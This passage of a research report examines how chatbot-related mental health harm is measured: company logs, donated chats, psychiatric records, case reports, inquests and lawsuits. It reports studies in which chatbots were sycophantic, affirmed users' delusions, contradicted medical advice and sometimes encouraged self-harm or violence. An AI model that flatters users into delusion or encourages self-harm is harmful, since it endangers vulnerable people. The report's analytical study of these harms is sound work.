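OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. Because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly affect the result. The two suicide figures also can't be compared directly, because the share of messages includes hints of suicidal thoughts, while the 0.15% of users includes only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent.

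The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The two groups together contain between 1.2 million people (if the groups are identical) and 2.4 million (if nobody is in both), so "millions" is right only if the overlap is small.

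A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over a year would be 0.15% if the same users showed suicidal intent every week, and nearly 8% if different users did each week. OpenAI could find out which is closer by following accounts over time. The answer would matter for treatment, because people in constant danger need different help from people who have one terrible week.

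The figures aren't broken down by age. OpenAI's large study of how people use ChatGPT left out users under 18, according to Gizmodo. The company did not release its first report on teenagers' use until autumn 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Comparisons with the 2025 estimates will need care because OpenAI expects its measuring tools to keep changing.

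### Why rare conditions produce so many false alarms

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.07% of one million users, or 700 people, really are showing signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of them, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else. Then

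true flags = 700 × 0.90 = 630

false flags = 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999

apparent rate = (630 + 999) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.16%

The apparent rate is more than twice the true rate, and about 61% of the people flagged are not ill. There are so many healthy users that a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than all the ill users do, even though the classifier is decent.

Researchers who know how accurate the classifier is can correct for this:

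true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.07%. But if the researchers mistakenly believe that the specificity is 99.95%, it gives 0.13%, almost twice the true figure. Checking a few hundred messages by hand isn't enough to tell the two specificities apart. Even among 10,000 healthy users, the researchers would expect ten false flags at the true specificity and five at 99.95%, and chance alone could obscure that difference.

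OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so the published figure of 0.07% is compatible with different true shares. If it is the raw share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed the total. Even at that level, nearly all the flags could be false. But if the classifier misses half of the real cases and makes almost no false alarms, the true share is about 0.14%.

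Changing the classifier can also make users' health appear to change. If a company cuts its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the apparent rate in the example falls from 0.16% to 0.11%, even though no user's health has improved.

False alarms matter even more when a flag leads to action. If the classifier in the example decided when to alert parents, about three in five alerts would be mistaken. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more teenagers in danger. Chakarian's article covers a report of such misses, in which ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers had failed to alert parents.

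### Comparing logs with users' answers

OpenAI can both analyse the logs and survey the users. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did both in late 2024 with users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to the chatbot. They compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A pop-up on the website invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did.

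Classifiers labelled the transcripts, and no human read them. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and dependence. When one found something, narrower classifiers checked for related specific signs, such as pet names or requests for support. When none did, the program recorded those signs as absent without checking. This made it feasible to analyse over three million conversations, but the broad classifiers could miss a brief plea for support during an hour of homework, and the narrower ones would then never run.

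One study examined about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use, but a small number of people in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at its average user would conclude that emotional use hardly exists and overlook the people most likely to be vulnerable.

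Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also had more conversations that a classifier labeled as showing affection and support-seeking. This supports the labels, because a classifier's mistakes wouldn't normally match people's survey answers. But only about 400 people had both kinds of data, and they had all chosen to answer the survey. The survey was mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the match shows that the labels capture something about the relationship, but not whether anyone was better or worse off because of it. Over the three months, emotional signs mostly held steady or declined, but they kept increasing in a small group of users. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these users' lives caused the increase.

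Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, made a similar comparison without the company's help. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated chats, totaling 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

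When people had to choose one main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among people who donated conversations, 92.9% had at least one that the classifier labelled as companionship. The first and last figures can differ this much without users having hidden or forgotten what they were doing. Someone who mainly wants entertainment can truthfully say so and still sometimes talk to the chatbot as a companion, and the average donor gave about 20 conversations, only one of which had to be labelled as companionship for the donor to count. The paper also reports that just 47.8% of those who hadn't named companionship as their main purpose had such a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.9%, because people who named companionship were no more likely than others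 to donate.

People who used the chatbot more for companionship reported lower wellbeing, whichever way the researchers measured companionship. Each measure has different weaknesses, so the association probably doesn't result from how people describe their use. The survey measured wellbeing only once, so it can't show whether using the chatbot for companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek out companionship.

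More intense use, by contrast, was associated with higher wellbeing in the full survey, but not in the analysis that used the donated chats. The intensity scale may partly explain this. Besides time spent, the scale covers whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots, and people who are content with life may find that easier to agree with.

### What the delusional conversations contained

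Moore and colleagues studied 19 logs of chatbot conversations that had already gone badly wrong. Some users believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed that the chatbot was conscious or that someone was watching them. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and over a third attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

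After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged the user in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which appears to be the figure for discouragement.) No parent or clinician could have supplied this evidence without reading the logs. The evidence concerns older models, though, since 81% of the chats whose model was known were with GPT-4o.

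Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people already inclined to talk for a long time may be more likely to make them. The order of the messages doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same mood could lead someone both to declare love and to talk for longer.

The study also has no comparison group of people who came to no harm, so it can't show whether sycophancy was unusually common in these conversations. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 contained some. They say their categories describe these users and can't be used to identify delusional conversations in general.

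### Who gives researchers their chats

Data donation, in which users export their chat history and give it to researchers, lets outsiders study logs that a company won't share, but the donors are unlikely to be typical users. SPIRALS, the Stanford group behind the study of delusional conversations, recruits with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is a sensible way to find rare cases, but people who were helped by a chatbot have no reason to reply.

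Zhang and colleagues could examine this bias directly because they had survey answers from both donors and non-donors. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, reports a regression in which people with lower wellbeing were more likely to donate. Each extra point of wellbeing was associated with about 17% lower odds of donating (coefficient −0.19). Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more to chatbots also donated more often.

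The supplement is inconsistent about whether heavier users were more likely to donate their chats. The regression coefficient for intensity of use is −0.57, so each extra point of intensity multiplied the odds of donating by about 0.57, and the caption describes heavier users as less likely to donate. The text beneath it says donors had higher intensity. An error in the text seems the more likely explanation, because the text cites this regression as its evidence. Otherwise, both statements could be true if donors used chatbots more on average but less than other people with the same disclosure habits and length of use. If the regression is right, the donated chats underrepresent the most intense users, a group many readers would most want to know about.

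The researchers tried to correct for the bias with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results to account for it. Such a model is most convincing when it includes a factor that affects whether people donate but is unrelated to their wellbeing. A randomly varied payment would meet this condition, but every donor received the same $20 bonus. The researchers predicted donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which were also in their model of wellbeing. They left out disclosure and intensity, although both were strongly related to donating. The correction is better than none, but it depends heavily on assumptions that the data can't test.

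Entry rules narrow the sample further. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which suits a study of how use develops but excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT during a bad week and stopped, whether because it upset them or because they felt better. Samples also shrink when researchers ask for more data. Of 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, 425 agreed to give Sehgal and colleagues a second set of records. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed, but this doesn't show that the two groups were similar in health.

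Donation does have one big advantage over studies that record people from the start, because donors wrote most of their messages before anyone asked for them. Karnam and colleagues point out that users of WildChat, a free chatbot whose operators collect conversations for research, know in advance that others will see what they write. But donors can still hold things back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues let people choose which chats to share and black out sensitive passages, so a donor may remove the conversations that matter most.

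### What the logs leave out

A log covers one account on one service. Of the 408 donors in Sehgal and colleagues' study, 312 used another AI service more than once a month. A researcher who sees a woman's late-night ChatGPT conversations become less frequent may conclude that she is recovering, when she has moved them to a companion app. When a family shares a tablet, a father's questions about his divorce and his son's questions about girls can look as if they came from one very troubled person.

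Ages are uncertain too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company treats an account as a teenager's if the user states an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that the user is under 18. Either can be wrong, so a figure for distressed teenagers combines errors about age with errors about distress. If a service has many more adults than teenagers, mistaking even a small share of the adults for teenagers could make adults a large share of the teenage group.

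Role-play is hard to classify because a story can contain the same words as a real crisis. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions several times to separate the two, and still found mistakes. The problem also seems to affect the Character.AI results, in which 80.3% of the donated conversations involved emotional and social support. One of the supplement's three examples of such support is a user who asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict. That sounds much more like a fantasy character than a person with a problem. But a user who writes fiction may still be at risk. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a conscious version of one of the characters.

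A gap in a user's log is even harder to interpret. An account may go quiet because its owner has made friends, lost interest, gone into hospital or died. The London girl's log would have stopped when her parents took her phone, at the height of her illness. These gaps can make a whole service look safer. Suppose ten of 100 users write distressed messages in March. By April, five of them are in hospital and no longer writing, and the other five are still just as distressed. The share of active users in distress falls from 10% to about 5%, although nobody has recovered.

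The main limitation of chat logs is that they contain little about users' lives offline. A man may write that he will call his sister and never do it, or say nothing about a friend who visits every day. Researchers can't tell from the log whether he slept, went to work or followed the chatbot's advice unless he mentions it later.

### Who controls the logs

The companies have the complete logs and decide who may study them, which definitions to use and what to publish. Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities, and to publish their safety studies whatever the results.

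Having people read chat logs makes it possible to check how they were labeled, but it reduces users' privacy. No human read the conversations in OpenAI's voice study, which protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check the labels against what users had written. Moore and colleagues did read the flagged messages, and found that more than a third of the flags for violence were wrong. Human review is harder at ChatGPT's scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes how OpenAI's few reviewers fall behind on the disturbing messages they have to read.

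Donation gives users a say in who reads their chats. Karnam and colleagues explained the risks to donors, didn't collect the file with their profile details, and will delete the conversations within three years of finishing the project. But a conversation about a quarrel also contains information about the other person, who hasn't consented to the donation. Removing names helps only partly, since a few details about a school or a family illness can identify someone.

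Consent is also one reason there is so little independent evidence about minors. The donors to Karnam and colleagues and to Zhang and colleagues were all adults, and so were the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study, who compared their own accounts with their ChatGPT or Claude histories. In the study of delusional conversations, only four people gave their age, and all were at least 30. Most of what outsiders know about teenagers' conversations therefore comes from parents who found a log after a crisis, from lawsuits, or from the companies.

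Users also can't be sure who will own their chats. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 US attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, as the technology site TechSpot reported that November. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Character.AI says it will transfer user data to the buyer, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult is protected only if the company has worked out her real age.

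## What do clinical records show?

The people who write hospital records are trained to recognise psychosis, mania and suicidal risk, and no chatbot company controls what goes into those records. Two teams have searched large collections of these records for harm linked to chatbots.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes the earlier study, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. His team searched about 10.7 million notes that clinicians had written on all 53,974 people who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers then judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to each patient's symptoms, for instance by feeding a delusion or a preoccupation with calories. They judged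 that it might have for 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

The later study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 people. They classed 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients, as cases of "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

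The raters agreed on 86.1% of classifications. They would have agreed on roughly a third by chance, so kappa is about 0.8, which is good. But the raters read the same notes, so their agreement can't show whether the clinician who wrote a note was right about the chatbot.

Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had set off symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. At least seven patients must therefore have been in a first episode and already had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse. This is possible because a first episode often develops over months before anyone seeks treatment.

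The researchers suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger in a new patient. A doctor who meets a psychotic 20-year-old for the first time will ask what has changed lately and may conclude that a chatbot contributed, whereas a doctor treating a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years already has an explanation for his relapse.

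Neither study offers much evidence about children. The youngest of the 28 Vanderbilt patients was 17. About a quarter of the Danish services' patients were 17 or younger, but about three quarters of the 38 possible harm cases were 22 or older.

### From a harm to a search result

A harm appears in studies like these only if the person reaches care, someone mentions the chatbot, a clinician writes it down, and the search finds the note, so cases are lost at each step.

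Many people never reach care. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, about harm to themselves or someone they knew. Only 29.7% of the accounts mentioned seeing a health professional, and 21.1% mentioned a hospital admission. The true shares may be higher, because people leave out things they aren't asked about. For example, a previous psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 54.7% of the first-hand accounts but only 8.9% of those from relatives and others, whose form had no question about it. But people who write to a support group have probably seen worse harm than most, so the share who reach care could be lower among harmed users in general.

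Clinical records are especially likely to miss less dramatic harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among these harms. A student who stays up with a chatbot every night may fail a term without ever seeing a psychiatrist.

When people do reach care, their chatbot use may not come up. The best evidence is from a German clinic that asked every new patient about it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30.1% of 812 adult outpatients there had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. In the Danish records, only 0.23% of patients had a note mentioning a chatbot for any reason. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the German clinic asked in late 2025 and early 2026, when more people used chatbots. Another 236 German patients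 skipped the question, but even if none of them had used a chatbot, the share would be 23%, about 100 times the Danish figure. Growth in use is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most of it probably arose because Danish clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots.

Patients seldom tell their doctors that they have used AI. In *Generative AI use before medical visits* (2026), a Polish survey on social media, 82.5% of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit said they had not disclosed it. The survey didn't confirm that the visit took place, so some respondents may have had nobody to tell. Among the young Americans in McBain and colleagues' November survey, those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice. In *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues infer that some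 of the many who told nobody had probably seen a doctor they could have told.

Even a specialist team can take weeks to find out how much a patient uses a chatbot. The 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah had been in treatment for about six weeks, with little improvement, when his parents reported that he was becoming more secretive. According to Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, a peer-support worker then won his trust and confirmed how much he was using it. If he had moved away after a month, his record might have shown only that he wasn't responding to his medicine.

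A clinician who knows that a patient uses a chatbot may still leave this out of the notes. The conversations can be intimate, and other staff can read an electronic record. For *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?* (2022), Chivilgina, Elger and colleagues interviewed 20 Swiss psychiatrists, whose concerns included sharing sensitive information with others. A psychiatrist might write "spends evenings online" to protect the patient, or because the name of the app seems unimportant.

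Searching the records misses more cases. The Danish terms would miss a note that mentioned only Replika, Character.AI or "Noah". The Vanderbilt search used AI-related keywords but then excluded everyone without a psychotic disorder, so it couldn't find a girl without psychosis whose chatbot had encouraged her to starve herself. Researchers can also use language-processing programs, which look for descriptions as well as exact words, but these still can't find anything that wasn't written down. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach.

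These losses make an undercount very likely, but the records may also include cases in which the chatbot did no harm. A clinician may write down a parent's theory that the chatbot caused a relapse, and a researcher who reads the note may accept it. Some of the 38 Danish patients and the 28 at Vanderbilt might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

Østergaard's team stresses that its study doesn't document a causal relationship, but others have overlooked this. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) explains its label by stating that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions". This entry in a monitor of AI incidents doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

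### More harm or more attention?

The number of Danish notes that mentioned chatbots rose over time. Chatbots may have become more harmful, or more patients may have used them, or staff may have become more likely to ask and write about them. An example shows how much staff attention alone can do. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in a region every year. Of these, 30% reach care, the chatbot comes up with 20% of those, clinicians write down half of what they hear, and a search finds 80% of what they write. Then

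recorded cases = 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 24

The following year, after a run of newspaper stories, clinicians start asking. The chatbot now comes up with 40% of the patients, and clinicians write it down three times out of four:

recorded cases = 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 72

Recorded harm has tripled, although the number of people harmed has stayed the same. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying that part of the Danish increase is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the recorded cases are "the tip of the iceberg". Both can be true because a count can be far too low every year and still rise faster than actual harm.

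The same caution applies to the Vanderbilt cases. Clinicians documented 24 of them after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study, about 16 would have fallen in that period. The model could explain the excess, but chatbot use was also growing, and press coverage of "AI psychosis" gave clinicians a term for what they were seeing. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

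A health service could reduce the problem by asking every patient the same questions from a fixed date and recording every answer, including "no". *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) proposes topics to cover: what AI the patient uses and why, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their grasp of reality or their safety, and how it affects their daily functioning. Researchers could then divide the number of cases by the number of patients asked. Patients might still answer more frankly as chatbots became more familiar, but the trend in recorded cases would no longer depend on which clinicians had seen news coverage of the issue.

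### Why similar percentages don't confirm each other

The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of the total, the same percentage that OpenAI gives for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things.

| Source | Who or what was counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Patients with possible harm of any kind | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07% |
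| Danish records, delusions only | Patients whose main problem was delusions | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.02% |
| Vanderbilt records | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened, in the researchers' judgement | 215,712 patients in mental health care | 40 months | 0.013% |
| OpenAI, users | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | One week | 0.07% |
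| OpenAI, messages | Messages with such signs | All messages | Not stated | 0.01% |

OpenAI counted people who seemed ill, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. The Danish researchers counted people whom a chatbot might have harmed, including some with eating disorders or obsessions but no sign of psychosis. OpenAI's figure is a share of ChatGPT users, while the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. The Danish share also depends on how long the study ran. If it had ended a year earlier, the researchers would have found fewer cases and the two shares would not have matched.

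The Vanderbilt researchers make a stronger claim, that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures for users and messages. Applying OpenAI's rate to their patients is one way to test this. If all 215,712 had used ChatGPT every week and shown signs of psychosis or mania as often as other users, about 150 would have shown signs in any one week. Over the 176 weeks of the study, the total would have been about 150 people if they were the same ones each week, or about 25,000 if each week's cases were independent of the last, whereas the researchers found 28.

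The 150 falls to about 30 if we assume that only one patient in five used ChatGPT each week and that the same people showed signs throughout. But equally reasonable assumptions would produce totals in the thousands, and psychiatric patients should show signs of psychosis more often than the average user. OpenAI's 0.01% looks closer to 0.013%, but it is a share of messages and can't confirm a share of people. The two sets of figures measure such different things that they neither contradict nor support each other.

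The researchers also describe their rate as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis. Only patients with that diagnosis could count as cases, but the denominator includes everyone in mental health care. If 5% of everyone in care had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those patients would be about 0.26%, or 20 times the published figure. That rate might be more useful to a psychiatrist who treats psychosis.

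The Danish and Vanderbilt results are easier to compare with each other. The Danish share looks five times as high, but most of the difference disappears when only delusions are counted (0.02% against 0.013%). With only 11 and 28 cases, chance could explain the rest. Even so, both studies relied on clinicians mentioning chatbots unprompted, so they could easily have missed the same kinds of patient.

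### What case reports add

A case report describes one patient in detail, usually with the order of events, the findings on examination, the treatment and the result, whereas a record search only places the patient in a category. The Danish researchers couldn't publish the details of their 38 cases because readers might have identified the patients. The report on the man who talked to Noah shows that a chatbot can do harm by encouraging a patient to skip his antipsychotic. But his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, which guaranteed that he got the medicine, so his recovery doesn't show how much spending less time with the chatbot helped him.

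Case reports can establish that something happens and suggest what to look for, but they can't show how often it happens. Doctors write up patients who are unusual or instructive, and are less likely to write up a man who went to hospital after his chatbot told him to. Nobody knows how many patients like those in the reports were never written up, or how many people used chatbots in the same way without trouble. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 review that catalogued 26 apparent cases of psychosis in the context of heavy chatbot use, but dividing 26 by the number of chatbot users would produce a meaningless rate.

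Counting the entries in a collection of cases can also overstate the number of patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) numbers its sources as cases, but "Case 21" is an expert commentary about people with serious mental illness in general and "Case 22" is a review of other studies. The same person may also appear in a news story, a case report and several reviews.

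A case report is much more useful when it includes the chat log, because readers can check what the chatbot wrote. Shah and Morrin print excerpts in which a chatbot corroborated a manic patient's delusions and contradicted medical advice. They presented these excerpts in June 2026 as a novel insight into something known mainly from the news, which suggests that few earlier reports had included any. In the London case, the parents found the log, and the report summarises it. The report on Noah contains no log, and the patient's safety plan included deleting his chat history. This may have been sensible treatment, but it also destroyed the best evidence of what Noah had told him. A clinic could save a copy first if the patient consents.

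Excerpts from a chat log may not be representative, because someone selected them. Ten alarming replies might come from a conversation in which the chatbot urged the patient to see a doctor fifty times, or from one in which it never did. Case reports would be easier to assess if doctors stated how much of the log they read and how they chose the passages.

### Deaths, inquests and lawsuits

Clinical records can also miss people who die. Four accounts in Morrin and colleagues' collection described a suicide. All four were written by someone other than the person who died, and none was verified. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist, for example, could not have recorded her suicidal thoughts because, NPR reported, she shared them only with ChatGPT.

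An inquest can recover some of this evidence. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* summarises the hearing on a teenager who died in England in May 2025. Police examined his phone and found that he had asked ChatGPT about suicide shortly before his death. His parents told the court they had not known he was struggling, so their account could not have replaced the evidence from his phone, and neither could a health record.

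Coroners draw narrow conclusions from such evidence. In England and Wales, they must establish who died, and how, when and where, according to *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests* (Carter, 2026). They don't have to decide whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. They must also write a "prevention of future deaths" report if the evidence reveals a continuing risk to others that someone should act on. These reports can go to technology companies, and Gritt (2025) addressed one, *Leo Barber*, to Google after a child's death. Such a report raises a concern about future deaths but doesn't determine what caused the death that prompted it.

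The absence of a prevention report doesn't show that a chatbot played no part, either. At the hearing about the teenager, the coroner said he was concerned about the impact of AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope, according to The Guardian (2026). A researcher who counted only prevention reports could therefore miss a death even though police had found chatbot evidence and the coroner had raised concerns. Inquests would be more informative if police checked for chatbot use in every suspected suicide and recorded when they found none. Researchers could then calculate the share of these deaths that involved chatbot use, but to judge its effect they would still need to know how many similar people who didn't die had used chatbots in the same way.

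Lawsuits can reveal more, but they start with one side's allegations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by the user himself, which alleges that a lack of safeguards drove him deeper into his delusions. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Its announcement is much better evidence of what the families allege than of what happened.

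The number of suits is also a poor measure of the number of harms. In the same week, eight American states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers, and filed complaints that share large identical passages. An evaluator should count a passage that appears in all eight complaints as one allegation.

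Court filings become more valuable if a case proceeds, because each side can then demand documents from the other. These may include the complete chat log, the company's internal tests and the plaintiff's medical history. Many cases settle before this evidence becomes public, and a settlement usually leaves open whether the chatbot caused the harm.

### Do the notes record any benefit?

The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Comparing these 32 patients with the 38 whose use was worrying doesn't show whether harm outweighs benefit, because clinicians mainly write about problems, and a patient who feels less lonely thanks to a chatbot may not mention it. The researchers also judged both groups from brief notes,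 without checking whether the constructive use helped or the worrying use did damage.

The Vanderbilt study could not have found a benefit because its three categories were neutral use, use that worsened psychosis, and delusions about AI. If a chatbot had persuaded someone to keep taking their medication, the raters would have had to classify that use as neutral.

Benefit is hard to find in clinical records partly because people who are doing well stay away from clinics. In the German study, 67.7% of the 121 patients who said they had used a chatbot in a personal crisis found it unhelpful. That result is worrying for people who end up in psychotherapy clinics, but it can't be applied to everyone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis, since those who got through it may never have sought treatment. Clinical records could also understate harm, because they would miss people whom a chatbot discouraged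 from seeking help.

### Clinical scores that patients fill in themselves

Some figures in clinical records are self-reports. The PHQ-9, one of the most widely used measures of depression, asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as at least moderate depression. A doctor may hand over the form and enter the total in the record, but the patient supplies every answer, so the score is subject to the same problems of memory, mood and concealment as other self-reports.

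A label like "moderate depression" can hide the fact that no clinician made a diagnosis. Kahlon and colleagues describe an online survey of 20,847 American adults in which more frequent AI use was associated with a 30% greater risk of moderate depression. The label there reflects the symptoms people reported. High scores can also have other causes. Someone who stays up late with a chatbot because she enjoys it will score points for poor sleep and tiredness even if she isn't depressed.

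Clinician-rated scales add information because an interviewer can follow up a vague answer and notice slow speech or agitation. For depression, though, much of the rating depends on what the patient says. Counting hospital admissions doesn't require a questionnaire, but admission depends on whether a bed is free and how willing the patient is to go.

An evaluator should find out who supplied the information behind a clinical outcome before treating it as independent evidence. The PHQ-9, for example, is a depression questionnaire that patients fill out themselves. If a user's PHQ-9 and loneliness scores both improve after she starts using a chatbot, the PHQ-9 doesn't independently confirm her account, because both scores come from her own answers.

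## How can a change be traced to the chatbot?

Suppose a clinician who knows nothing about the chatbot examines this user and finds that her depression has lifted. That finding confirms that she improved, but it doesn't show why. She may also have changed jobs, started an antidepressant or come to the end of a bad winter. None of the four sources can show what would have happened without the chatbot, so researchers have to design the study to estimate it, whichever source supplies the outcomes.

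### Distress can come before the chatbot

In October 2026, the suicide prevention charity the Jed Foundation and the advocacy group Common Sense Media published separate surveys of young Americans' chatbot use. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers both. Only the Jed Foundation's survey linked use to mental health, and the foundation put that link in its headline, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).

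The Jed Foundation, a charity, questioned more than 5,500 students in 21 schools and school districts that take part in its programmes. According to its preview of the results (2026), poor mental health, loneliness and a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour were more common among students who used AI for emotional support, companionship or advice on problems, or when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.

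Distress may lead students to use chatbots, rather than chatbot use causing distress. The survey asked about students' history, so a student who attempted suicide at 13 and first used a chatbot at 15 would strengthen the link. The survey also asked about using AI when sad. Students who are seldom sad have few occasions to do this, so some link with poor mental health would appear even if chatbots had no effect.

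Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, told NPR that the data can't show whether chatbot use or distress came first. The psychologist Anne Maheux, who wasn't involved, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that each may influence the other. In that case, a chatbot could be worsening teenagers' distress even if the distress came first.

### Something else can cause both

A confounder is a third factor that affects both chatbot use and the outcome. A survey of people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation found several possible confounders. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that those whose caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn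 to AI for Mental Health* reports that the heaviest users included victims of bullying and of violence at home. All of these could harm a young person's mental health even if they never used a chatbot.

An example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students face bullying. Half of them use AI for comfort, and 30% have suicidal thoughts whether they use it or not. Of the other 800, 20% use AI for comfort and 5% have suicidal thoughts, again regardless of use. Then

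users with suicidal thoughts = (30 + 8) ÷ (100 + 160) ≈ 14.6%

non-users with suicidal thoughts = (30 + 32) ÷ (100 + 640) ≈ 8.4%

The rate is 1.7 times as high among users, even though the chatbot had no effect. If the researchers had asked about bullying, they could compare bullied users with bullied non-users, and the difference would disappear. But they can adjust only for what they measured, and a yes-or-no question about bullying doesn't distinguish an unkind remark from a year of severe bullying.

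Friendship is another likely confounder. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a version of Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, found that people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and also had lower wellbeing.

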